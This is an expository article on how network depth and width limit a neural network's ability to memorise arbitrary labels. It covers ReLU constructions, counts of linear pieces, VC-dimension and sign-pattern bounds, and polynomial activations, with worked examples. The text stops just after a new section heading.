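# How network depth limits the memorisation of arbitrary labels

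## What does it mean for a network to fit arbitrary labels?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable constants. Training sets these constants using examples, each of which pairs an input with a label. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, written as a list of d numbers, and the label a code number for the object in the picture. A network memorises, or interpolates, a training set when it outputs the given label for each of the N training inputs. The labels can be arbitrary, even assigned by tossing coins, and the theory of memorisation concerns how large a network must be to fit every possible assignment of labels. A network can be large because it is wide, with many units in each layer, or because it is deep, with many layers, and much of the theory is about how depth helps.

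The question gained practical interest when experimenters found that standard image classifiers could also fit random labels when retrained on them, as Dirksen, Finke and Genzel recount in *Memorization With Neural Nets*. The size at which a perfect fit becomes possible also matters for the "double-descent" curve, on which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. The second fall begins around that size.

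### Neurons, layers and parameters

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. For the ReLU (rectified linear unit), that function is σ(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Plotted against a single input x, a ReLU neuron's output has one bend, with a flat line on one side and a sloped line on the other.

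In a fully connected feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, write the first hidden layer as h₁ = σ(A₀x + b₀), the second as h₂ = σ(A₁h₁ + b₁), and so on up to the L-th. The output is A_L h_L + b_L, with no activation function. The matrices A hold the weights, the vectors b hold the biases, and the activation function σ acts on each entry separately. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, the width W is the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer, and the parameter count P is the number of weights and biases.

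In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) draw a network with three inputs, hidden layers of four, three and four neurons, and two outputs. It has depth three, width four and 16 + 15 + 16 + 10 = 57 parameters. If every hidden layer has W neurons, each step from one hidden layer to the next adds W² weights and W biases, so the parameter count P is of order W²L in a deep network.

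Definitions of depth differ between papers, so anyone comparing their theorems has to convert. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) and *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) both include the output layer in the depth. The second paper also uses W for the number of parameters. A "two-layer" network usually has one hidden layer. Miscounting by one is immaterial for a network thousands of layers deep, but a theorem about three-layer networks may well concern two hidden layers, and the same mistake would change that result.

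Most of the theorems give orders of magnitude rather than exact numbers. A quantity is O(N) if it stays below some constant times N, and Ω(N) if it stays above some positive constant times N. It is Θ(N) if both hold. So 3N + 50 is Θ(N), and it is also O(N²), though that bound is much looser. A tilde, as in Õ(√N), means that logarithmic factors are omitted too. These factors can be significant. For a million points, √N is 1,000, while √(N log₂ N), which is also Õ(√N), is about 4,500. Vardi and colleagues omit logarithms of the number of possible labels and of the inverse distance between points, as well as those of N. If two points are only 2⁻ᴺ apart, the logarithm of that inverse distance is of order N, and the tilde then hides the largest term in the formula.

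### Four points on a line

Take the inputs 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 with the labels 0, 1, 0, 1. This is a small case of a problem that Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built from evenly spaced points whose labels change as often as possible. One hidden layer of three ReLU neurons fits it:

F(x) = 4σ(x) − 8σ(x − 1/4) + 8σ(x − 1/2)

| x | 4σ(x) | −8σ(x − 1/4) | 8σ(x − 1/2) | F(x) |
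|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The graph bends at 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and its successive slopes are 0, 4, −4 and 4. Only the bends at 1/4 and 1/2 lie strictly between the first and last data points, and at least two are needed there because the graph has to rise, fall and rise again. Two neurons are still not enough, because they would have to produce three straight pieces with positive, negative and positive slopes. If both neurons' outputs slope on the same side of their bends, one of the outer pieces is flat. If they slope on opposite sides, the middle piece is either flat or has a slope equal to the sum of the two positive outer slopes, so it cannot be negative.

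The network has ten parameters: three input weights, three hidden biases, three output weights and an output bias of zero. Petersen and Zech measure a network's size by counting its non-zero parameters, which gives eight. Vardi and colleagues count the non-zero connections between neurons, which gives six.

To fit another labelling, we can keep the hidden layer and change only the output bias c and the output weights a₁, a₂, a₃. At x = 0 all three neurons output zero, so c must equal the first label. At x = 1/4 only the first neuron is active, so the second label fixes a₁. The labels at the next two points then fix a₂ and a₃ in turn. The network can therefore fit any four labels, including all sixteen binary labellings. Fitting arbitrary labels means that the same architecture can fit every labelling, with weights that may differ from one labelling to another.

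Depth offers another way to fit the alternating labels. Telgarsky's mirror map, m(x) = σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2)), rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Applying it once sends the four points to 0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, and applying it again sends them to 0, 1, 0, 1. A third application would fit alternating labels on eight points at half the spacing. This takes fewer units because adding a piecewise linear function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, whereas composing them can give as many as k·l. The number of pieces can therefore multiply from layer to layer, but only adds up within a layer. But repeated folding produces a regular zigzag, which labels chosen by coin toss generally do not follow, so this example does not show that a deep network can fit every labelling with few units.

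### Which sets of points?

An architecture memorises N points if, for every permitted data set of N inputs and labels, some choice of weights makes the output equal the label at every input. Whether an architecture can do this depends largely on which data sets are permitted.

The weakest requirement is that an architecture can fit every labelling of one favourable set of inputs. An architecture shatters a set of N points when it can produce all 2ᴺ binary labellings of that set; Bartlett and colleagues take the binary label from the sign of the output. The size of the largest set it can shatter is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* shows how much the choice of set can matter, using straight lines in the plane, which are simpler than any network. Each line gives one label to the points on one side and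 the other label to the points on the other. Lines can shatter three points that form a triangle, because a line can separate any one of them from the other two. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from them, and if all four lie on one line, no line can produce alternating labels. The VC dimension of lines is therefore three. However, lines cannot produce alternating labels on three points in a row either, so the largest N for which they can shatter *every* set is two.

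Many theorems require the points to be in general position, which excludes coincidences that the slightest shift would remove, such as three points lying on a line. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) defines this to mean that no hyperplane of the d-dimensional input space contains more than d of the points. When d = 1, the points only have to be distinct. Dirksen and colleagues use the term differently, requiring any d of the points to be linearly independent as vectors. The points (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) satisfy this condition even though they lie on a line.

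Some sets of points in general position are harder to fit than others. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k − 1)/2 Parameters*, proved that certain smooth families of functions with P parameters cannot shatter some sets of 2P + 2 points. These sets fill an open region, so moving the points slightly does not make them shatterable. The paper gives a slightly weaker result for piecewise smooth functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

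Distance between the inputs does help. Yang and Yang place the inputs in the unit ball, with every two at least δ apart; in the four-point example, δ is 1/4. The number of points, N, limits how large δ can be. Balls of radius δ/2 around the points do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 1 + δ/2, so comparing volumes gives N ≤ (1 + 2/δ)ᵈ. On a line with δ = 1/4, this allows at most nine points. The points from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/4 reach this bound. For fixed d, δ therefore has to shrink at least as fast as a constant times N^(−1/d).

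Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, measure separation by the ratio of the largest distance between two inputs to the smallest. They calculate that the base-two logarithm of this ratio is below 17 for ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs, so the condition is mild for such data.

The strongest requirement is that the network can fit arbitrary labels on every set of distinct points. One architecture must then work however close together the points are, whereas for δ-separated points the size of the network may depend on δ. The two requirements therefore differ, even though any finite set of distinct points is δ-separated for some positive δ.

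An architecture that memorises every δ-separated set of N points also shatters at least one set of N points, provided that a δ-separated set of that size exists. Vardi and colleagues note that an upper bound on the VC dimension therefore also limits memorisation. A large VC dimension does not imply that an architecture can memorise every such set, because it guarantees only that at least one set of that size can be shattered, as the example of lines in the plane shows.

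### Which labels?

With C possible labels, N points can be labelled in Cᴺ ways, so four points have 16 labellings with binary labels and 10,000 with ten possible labels. Writing down one labelling takes N log₂ C bits, which is why log C appears repeatedly in the bounds. In most of these theorems, the network has a single output that must equal the label, a whole number from 1 to C.

Papers differ on how closely the network's output must match the label. Yang and Yang require equality, while Park and colleagues require that for every ε > 0, some choice of weights brings the output within ε of the label. The difference is slight when the labels are whole numbers, because rounding the output removes any error below one half.

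Fitting real-valued labels exactly can take a much larger network than fitting them approximately. Vardi and colleagues point out that one can divide a bounded range into intervals of length ε and treat each interval as a class, so fitting real labels to within ε takes no larger a network than fitting about 1/ε classes. Yang and Yang cite a proof that a ReLU network needs Ω(N) parameters to fit real labels exactly at arbitrary distinct points. Theorems on binary labels and theorems on real labels can therefore give very different sizes for the same N without contradicting each other.

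### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All these definitions require only that the right weights exist. A proof can use weights chosen by hand, as in the four-point example. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error downhill and may stop without reaching the right weights.

Finding the weights can be hard for any method. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) examines how hard it is to decide whether a given ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit given data exactly. With two inputs and two outputs, this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables with whole-number coefficients has a real root. With one output it is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The paper also shows that some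 data sets with whole-number coordinates can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. These are worst cases, and Bertschinger and colleagues stress that good heuristics may still exist. The difficulty also vanishes when the network has more hidden neurons than data points, because an exact fit then always exists unless the data give one input two labels.

Proofs that gradient descent will fit arbitrary labels have tended to need much larger networks than proofs that a fitting network exists. Bubeck and colleagues show that about 4N/d hidden neurons are enough to fit arbitrary real labels for N points in general position in d dimensions, but in the early training guarantees they review, the number of neurons grows as a large power of N. Later work reduced this to the order of N/d, at least for random inputs with random labels. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024)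 reports cases in which trained networks could perfectly fit only training sets with far fewer samples than the network had parameters.

A lower bound on size also applies to trained networks, because if no weights let a network of a given depth and width fit the data, training cannot find any. A construction shows only that a network of a certain size can fit the data if each weight is set by hand, and training may not find such weights.

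## Is any depth needed if the network may be as wide as it likes?

For the usual activation functions, one hidden layer is enough. Bubeck and colleagues give a short proof that N neurons in that layer can fit any real labels on N distinct points if the activation function is not a polynomial. Each neuron's outputs on the N training inputs form a list of N numbers, and the output layer computes a weighted sum of these lists. If N neurons have linearly independent lists, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the output layer can produce every possible list of labels. With a non-polynomial activation function, the lists of all possible neurons span the space of labellings, so N neurons with linearly independent lists must exist. As in the four-point example, the hidden layer can stay the same when the labels change.

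### One neuron for each point

This proof does not identify the neurons. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives an explicit ReLU network with 2N + d parameters. Its neurons all share the same input weights, a vector a with d entries, but have different biases.

Call the inputs z₁, …, z_N. The first step is to choose a so that the projections tᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. Two inputs have equal projections only if a is perpendicular to the line joining them. Each pair of inputs therefore rules out one hyperplane of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space. Next, number the inputs in order of their projections and put one bias just below each projection:

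b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < b_N < t_N

The network is c(z) = w₁σ(a·z − b₁) + … + w_Nσ(a·z − b_N). At the input zᵢ, neuron j outputs tᵢ − bⱼ if j ≤ i and zero if j > i. Fitting the labels y₁, …, y_N therefore means solving

w₁(t₁ − b₁) = y₁
w₁(t₂ − b₁) + w₂(t₂ − b₂) = y₂

and so on, with one new unknown in each equation. The new unknown wᵢ has the coefficient tᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so the equations can always be solved from the top down:

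wᵢ = [yᵢ − w₁(tᵢ − b₁) − … − wᵢ₋₁(tᵢ − bᵢ₋₁)] / (tᵢ − bᵢ)

The parameters are the d entries of a, the N biases and the N output weights.

For example, the inputs could be the corners of a square, with the same label at opposite corners. With a = (1, 2), the projections are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the biases can be −1/2, 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2.

| Input | Projection | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Label |
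|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 7/2 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The top row gives w₁ = 2. The second then gives w₂ = −6, the third w₃ = 8 and the last w₄ = −6.

These weights are much larger than the labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest bounding them through the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of neuron outputs, which equals the smallest of the gaps tᵢ − bᵢ. That eigenvalue alone does not bound the weights, because the matrix is not symmetric. In the example, every eigenvalue is 1/2. If the matrix were symmetric, the weight vector would be at most twice as long as the label vector, or about 2.8, but its actual length is about 11.8.

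The count of 2N + d also depends on the neurons sharing their input weights. In an ordinary fully connected network, each neuron has its own. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives the total for that case as (d + 2)N. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 2N + d is 103,072 and (d + 2)N is about 154 million.

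If the points may lie anywhere, a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons can't be much narrower than this. Fitting alternating labels on N points of a line requires a function with at least N − 1 straight pieces, and k neurons produce at most k + 1, so the layer needs at least N − 2 neurons.

### Several points for each neuron

A much narrower layer is enough if the points are in general position. Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, studied threshold neurons, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches zero and 0 otherwise. Earlier constructions needed N − 1 of them to fit any binary labels. Baum showed that ⌈N/d⌉ (N/d rounded up) are enough, and described labellings that no smaller hidden layer can fit.

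Bubeck and colleagues start by picking d points with the label 1. Some hyperplane passes through all of them, and because the data are in general position, it contains no other data point. One threshold neuron switches on just before this hyperplane and another just after it. Their difference is 1 in a thin slab around the hyperplane, which contains only the d chosen points, and 0 everywhere else. More slabs cover the remaining points with label 1. If most points have label 1, the slabs can cover the points with label 0 instead, with one extra neuron to reverse the output. At most N/2 points then need slabs, and each slab uses two neurons to cover up to d points, so the total is about N/d neurons. This version can need up to three more than that.

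Real labels require a slab on which the output can vary. Let the hyperplane consist of the points x with u·x = b, and take the pair of ReLU neurons

[σ((u + ηv)·x − b) − σ(u·x − b)] / η

for a very small number η. At the data points with u·x > b, this pair gives v·x, and at those with u·x < b it gives zero. Subtracting a second pair with a slightly larger b leaves v·x inside a thin slab and zero outside. The slab contains d data points and v has d entries, so v can be chosen to make v·xᵢ equal the label at each of them. Every group of d points takes four neurons, which makes 4⌈N/d⌉ in all.

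The last step needs the d points to be linearly independent as vectors, which general position does not guarantee. For instance, the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line through the origin, so v·x at the second is twice its value at the first for every v. If the bias of the first neuron in each pair also shifts in proportion to η, the function on the slab becomes v·x plus a constant, and this extra unknown gives the equations a solution.

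For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, Baum's count is 17 threshold neurons and the ReLU count is 68. The number of parameters falls much less. Each neuron has 3,072 input weights, a bias and an output weight, so the 17 neurons have 52,258 parameters and the 68 have 209,032, both more than N. Baum also showed, by counting labellings, that a threshold network needs at least N/log₂N weights to produce every labelling, so threshold neurons could reduce the parameter count below N by at most a logarithmic factor.

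The slabs also require large weights. Bubeck and colleagues define the total weight of a network with one hidden layer as the sum, over its neurons, of the size of the output weight times the length of the vector of input weights and bias. Earlier work had found that this sum predicts how well a network does on new data better than the number of neurons does. In the ReLU construction, η must be small enough that no data point falls between the hyperplanes of the two neurons in a pair. If N points are spread at random over a sphere, one of them is typically so close to these hyperplanes that η can be at most of order 1/(N√d). The construction divides by η, so each pair has a weight of order at least N√d, and the N/d groups together have a total weight of order at least N²/√d.

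Far smaller weights might be enough. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for some data sets on the unit sphere, any one-hidden-layer ReLU network that removes even half the squared error has a total weight of at least √N/8. Summed over the data, a single neuron of weight one can match random labels only by an amount of order √N, while a fit needs a match of order N. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for a million points in 10,000 dimensions is 1,000, while the slabs have a total weight of 10 billion. Bubeck and colleagues also construct a network whose total weight is of order √N up to logarithmic factors, but it fits the labels only approximately, requires inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and may leave out on the order of d points. These results do not show whether an exact fit is possible with such small weights and about N/d neurons.

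### What a second hidden layer saves

Two hidden layers with about √N neurons each are enough to memorise N labels, even for points on a line. Huang showed this in 2003 for sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and for fits with arbitrarily small error. In Yun and colleagues' description of the construction, Huang divides the data into K groups of N/K points. The first hidden layer has N/K neurons with random input weights, and with probability one their lists of outputs are linearly independent on every group. The second hidden layer has one neuron per group, with N/K incoming weights to fit that group's labels. Another 2K neurons in the first layer act as filters that let through only the points of each second-layer neuron's own group.

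The saving comes from the connections between the layers. If K neurons each have N/K incoming weights, they have N adjustable weights in total, but the two layers contain only N/K + 3K neurons. The best choice of K reduces the number of neurons to 2√(3N), or about 3,460 for a million points.

Random input weights do not work for ReLU neurons, because the flat part of the function can make the lists dependent. Yun and colleagues instead choose the weights so that each data point has its own pattern of activity in the hidden layers, and they need no filters. Two hidden layers of widths W₁ and W₂ can fit any N distinct points with real labels between −1 and 1 if

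4⌊W₁/4⌋⌊W₂/4⌋ ≥ N,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A width of about 2√N in both layers satisfies this. For a million points that is 2,000 neurons per layer, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 999,998 in the worst case. The number of parameters is 4N + (2d + 6)√N + 1, which comes to 4,026,001 for a million points in ten dimensions. So the second layer removes nearly all of the neurons and still leaves about four parameters per point.

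Yun and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. It covers networks with one output, one or two hidden layers, and an activation function made of p straight pieces. With one hidden layer, some set of N distinct points is impossible to fit if (p − 1)W₁ + 2 < N. With two, the condition is

p(p − 1)W₁W₂ + (p − 1)W₂ + 2 < N.

The proof again counts the straight pieces of the output. For ReLU, p is 2, and two equally wide layers need at least 707 neurons each for a million points. The true minimum therefore lies between 707 and 2,000. The bound is for the worst set of points, so it does not contradict the result that much narrower networks are enough for points in general position. It does not apply to sigmoid neurons, which have no straight pieces, or to networks with three or more hidden layers.

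Yun and colleagues extend only the construction to deeper networks. Successive pairs of layers can each fit part of the data, with a few extra neurons to carry the inputs and results forward, so the number of points the network can fit again grows in proportion to the number of connections. They conjecture that no depth can improve on this proportion for real labels. When the points are separated and there are only a limited number of possible labels, depth can reduce the number of parameters needed to well below N, as in the narrow networks that Yang and Yang discuss.

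A third hidden layer helps when the network has a separate output for each class. The construction with two hidden layers would need about 63,000 neurons per layer for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Yun and colleagues avoid this by giving each class a single number. The first two hidden layers fit these numbers, and the third turns them back into 1,000 outputs. Layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons are then enough.

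Threshold neurons behave differently. Baum had suggested that two hidden layers with about √N threshold neurons might be enough for suitably restricted inputs. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations*, came close to confirming this for deeper networks and for inputs of length one that are sufficiently far apart. The theorem requires at least a constant times N log⁵N connections, not counting those into the first two hidden layers. For a million points log⁵N is about 500,000, so the theorem is informative about growth rates but not practical sizes. Some assumption about separation is unavoidable. On a line, m threshold neurons in the first hidden layer distinguish at most m + 1 intervals. Points in the same interval produce identical outputs in that layer, so no later layer can give them different labels. Alternating labels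 on N points of a line therefore require N − 1 neurons in the first hidden layer, however deep the network is.

### Polynomial activation functions

If the activation function is a polynomial, extra width cannot make up for missing depth. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, examine networks whose neurons square their weighted sums. Taking a weighted sum of polynomials does not raise their degree, and squaring doubles it, so a network with L such hidden layers outputs a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ in the inputs. For an activation function of degree p, the limit is pᴸ. Extra neurons can change the polynomial's coefficients but cannot raise this limit.

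A polynomial of degree at most D in d variables has binomial(d + D, d) coefficients, one for each product of variables that can occur in it. Its values at N fixed points are weighted sums of these coefficients. If N is larger than the number of coefficients, the possible lists of values fill only a part of the N-dimensional space of labellings, and some labelling is out of reach. Memorising N points therefore requires

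N ≤ binomial(d + pᴸ, d).

The limit holds for every set of N points. It applies to binary labels as well, since the labellings with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere span the whole space of labellings. It also applies when the outputs only need to have the right sign. When N exceeds the limit, there are fixed numbers c₁, …, c_N, not all zero, for which the sum of cᵢ times the output at point i is always zero. No network's output can have the same sign as cᵢ at every point where cᵢ is not zero, because the sum would then be positive.

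For squaring neurons, where p = 2, the largest possible N is as follows.

| Hidden layers | Highest degree | Largest N for d = 1 | Largest N for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 66 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 43,758 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 5,311,735 |

A million points in ten dimensions thus require at least four hidden layers. In one dimension, the limit for L hidden layers is 2ᴸ + 1 points. Nineteen layers allow at most 524,289 points and twenty allow 1,048,577, so a million points require at least twenty. In high dimensions, little depth is required. With 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10 images, the limit for a single hidden layer of squaring neurons is about 4.7 million points.

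Enough depth removes the obstacle, because polynomials of high enough degree can take any values at N distinct points. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir use this fact in *An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks* (2013) to build a network layer by layer. The first layer computes linear functions of the input, and each later layer multiplies outputs of the previous layer by outputs of the first. The algorithm keeps a product only if its list of values on the N data points is not a weighted sum of the lists from neurons already kept, so the network never needs more than N neurons before the output. The output neuron receives connections from all layers. But each layer raises the degree by only one, so N points on a line can need N − 1 layers.

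Squaring neurons need far fewer layers if the layers are wide enough. The product of two quantities f and g equals [(f + g)² − (f − g)²]/4, so a layer of squaring neurons can multiply any two polynomials that the previous layer can supply. L layers can therefore produce every polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. To fit N distinct points in any dimension, one can project them onto a line, as Zhang and colleagues do, and pass a polynomial of degree N − 1 through the labels. Twenty layers are thus always enough for a million points. Points that lie on a line in ten-dimensional space are the least favourable case and need all twenty, because along that line the output is a polynomial in one variable. The four layers in the table are the minimum for the most favourable points in ten dimensions.

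## At a given width, how deep must the network be?

If the width W is fixed, the depth L must grow with the number of points N. Counting the straight pieces in a network's output shows that L must grow at least in proportion to log N. Counting the labellings a network can produce raises this lower bound to about √N, and if the labels can be any real numbers, L must grow in proportion to N. The requirement is also stricter when a network must handle every set of points, however close together.

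### Counting straight pieces

Suppose the network has a single input x. On any interval where all the outputs of one layer are linear in x, the weighted sum at each neuron of the next layer is also linear. This sum crosses zero at most once, so each ReLU adds at most one bend, and W neurons cut the interval into at most W + 1 parts. The output layer takes a weighted sum, which adds no bends, so L hidden layers produce at most (W + 1)ᴸ pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, derive this limit as a special case of a bound for any input dimension. They also show that some network reaches it exactly if every layer has at least three neurons.

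As with a single hidden layer, alternating labels on N points of a line need at least N − 1 pieces. Therefore

(W + 1)ᴸ ≥ N − 1, or L ≥ log(N − 1)/log(W + 1).

For a million points and a width of 100, two hidden layers give at most 10,201 pieces and three give up to 1,030,301, so the network needs at least three.

Three layers are also enough for this labelling if the points are evenly spaced. A layer of 100 neurons can compute a zigzag that goes up and down fifty times between 0 and 1 over the unit interval, which makes 100 pieces. Applying this zigzag three times, as with Telgarsky's mirror map, gives one with a million pieces. A better bound for evenly spaced points therefore has to use other labellings.

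The argument also depends on the points lying on a line. When the input has many dimensions, extra depth does not always allow more linear pieces. Serra and colleagues prove that if the input has at least as many dimensions as the network has neurons, a single layer containing all the neurons can produce more pieces than several layers of equal width. Every combination of active and inactive neurons can occur in the single layer. In a deeper network, some regions have only a few active neurons in an early layer. The outputs of that layer vary in only a few directions there, so later layers cannot cut those regions into many parts.

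### Counting sign patterns

To fit every binary labelling of N fixed points, a network must be able to produce all 2ᴺ patterns of output signs. We can therefore ask how many patterns it can produce as its P parameters vary.

The answer would be simple if the outputs were polynomials in the parameters. With one parameter, a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so m polynomials have at most mD roots between them. These roots cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. Warren's lemma, from 1968, extends this idea to several variables. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, m polynomials of degree at most D in n variables, with n ≤ m, have at most

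2(2emD/n)ⁿ

sign patterns, where e is about 2.718. For 100 linear functions of ten variables, this allows about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ patterns, whereas 100 independent signs would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of functions appears in the base and the number of variables in the exponent, so adding more functions soon leaves most patterns out of reach.

The output of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in its parameters, because neurons switch on and off as the parameters change. Bartlett and colleagues deal with this one layer at a time:

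1. At each of the N inputs, the weighted sum in each first-layer neuron is a polynomial of degree one in the parameters. With W neurons there are NW such polynomials. Warren's lemma limits their sign patterns, and so limits the number of regions into which they divide the space of parameters.
2. Within one region, it is settled which first-layer neurons are active at which inputs. Each neuron's output is then either zero or its weighted sum, so the weighted sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree two.
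3. Applying the lemma again inside each region divides it further. Each layer raises the degree by one.
4. After L hidden layers, the N outputs are polynomials of degree at most L + 1 within each region. A last application of the lemma limits their signs.

Multiplying the limits from all these steps gives a limit on the total number of patterns. The logarithm of this limit is roughly the sum of the exponents, times a logarithmic factor. The exponent for each layer is the number of parameters up to and including that layer, because the polynomials there depend on all of them. Each parameter is therefore counted at its own layer and at every later one, so with equal widths the exponents add up to about PL/2.

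The network can shatter N points only if this total is at least 2ᴺ, so its VC dimension is O(PL log P). Since P is of order W²L, memorising binary labels requires

W²L² log(WL) ≳ N,

where ≳ means "at least some positive constant times". At a fixed width, the depth must therefore grow at least like √N, apart from the logarithm.

The same proof shows why threshold neurons behave differently. Once we fix which neurons are active, a layer of threshold neurons outputs fixed zeros and ones, so the next layer's weighted sums depend only on its own parameters. Each parameter therefore counts once, and the VC dimension is O(P log U), where U is the number of neurons. Depth affects this bound only through P and U. A ReLU neuron's output still depends on earlier weights, so those weights can affect every later layer.

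Alternatively, we can apply Warren's lemma only once. A network with U hidden neurons has at most 2ᵁ combinations of active and inactive neurons at any one input. We can list the polynomials for every combination in advance, including those that never occur. The number of polynomials is then exponential in U, but this adds only a factor of about U to the logarithm of the lemma's bound, and each parameter counts once. The resulting bound on the VC dimension is O(PU), which Bartlett and colleagues prove by a closely related argument. This is usually weaker than O(PL log P). But if the width is constant, U is of order L, and the bound becomes O(PL), without the logarithm. The network's depth must therefore be at least of order √N.

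The layer-by-layer bound is close to the best possible upper bound on VC dimension. Bartlett and colleagues also construct networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times PL log(P/L), which has the same order as the upper bound unless L is nearly as large as P. Park and colleagues point out that, by the layer-by-layer bound, networks of constant depth need at least order N/log N parameters. For the number of parameters to grow more slowly than that, the depth must grow with N.

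### Real labels

When the labels can be any real numbers in some interval, the network needs at least as many parameters as there are points. Yang and Yang explain the proof, which comes from a 2022 paper by Yunfei Yang, Zhen Li and Yang Wang. For N fixed, distinct inputs, the map from the P parameters to the N outputs is continuous and piecewise polynomial. Within any bounded region of parameter values, a small change in the parameters therefore changes the outputs by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

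Such a map cannot fill a space of higher dimension than the one it starts from. A unit cube of parameters can be divided into about (1/ε)ᴾ small cubes of side ε, and the outputs from each small cube lie in a ball whose radius is a constant times ε. In N dimensions, each ball has a volume of order εᴺ, so all of them together have a volume of order εᴺ⁻ᴾ. If N is greater than P, this tends to zero as ε shrinks, so the outputs from the unit cube have zero volume. Countably many unit cubes cover the whole parameter space, so the full set of reachable outputs also has zero volume. The network therefore cannot fit every list of N labels from an interval, however large its weights are.

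The network must therefore have at least as many parameters as there are points (P ≥ N), so W²L ≳ N. This bound holds for every set of N distinct inputs, however well separated, and for every interval of labels, however short. Depth then helps only by adding parameters, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of points a network can fit, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. The bound has the right order, because networks with W²L of order N can fit real labels on any N distinct points.

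The bound still applies if the outputs only have to come arbitrarily close to the labels. Finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the set of reachable outputs, and adding limit points to such a set does not raise its dimension. The bound no longer applies if the outputs may differ from the labels by a fixed amount, because the labels then reduce to a finite number of classes.

### A million points at width 100

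The table compares the three bounds for N = 1,000,000 and W = 100. The "rough" column leaves out constants and logarithms in the last two rows. The "exact" column keeps them, for a network with one input.

| Labels to fit | Requirement | Layers (rough) | Layers (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (W + 1)ᴸ ≥ N − 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Every binary labelling | W²L² ≳ N | 10 | 4 |
| Every real labelling | W²L ≳ N | 100 | 100 |

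For real-valued labels, counting parameters gives the exact depth needed. A network with one input and L hidden layers of 100 neurons has 301 + 10,100(L − 1) parameters, which is 990,101 for 99 layers and 1,000,201 for 100.

For binary labels, the constants matter a lot. Multiplying the limits from Warren's lemma shows that three hidden layers can produce at most about 2^714,000 sign patterns, which is too few. For four layers the limit is about 2^1,300,000, so the argument does not rule out four layers. The figure of ten describes how the bound grows and is not a proved minimum for this case. At larger N, the differences in growth matter much more than the constants. For ten billion points at the same width, the rough figures are 5, 1,000 and 1,000,000 layers.

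The formulas in W and L also treat the input dimension as fixed. With 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10 images, the first layer has 307,200 weights. Counting parameters then gives a minimum of 70 layers for real labels, and counting sign patterns does not rule out a single layer for binary labels. The extra inputs reduce the required depth only for favourable sets of points. If the points lie on a line, a network with many inputs computes the same functions along that line as a network with one input, so the figures in the table apply again.

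### Every set of points instead of some set

The sign-pattern bound limits only what a network can do on the most favourable set of N points, but memorisation usually means being able to fit arbitrary labels on every permitted set.

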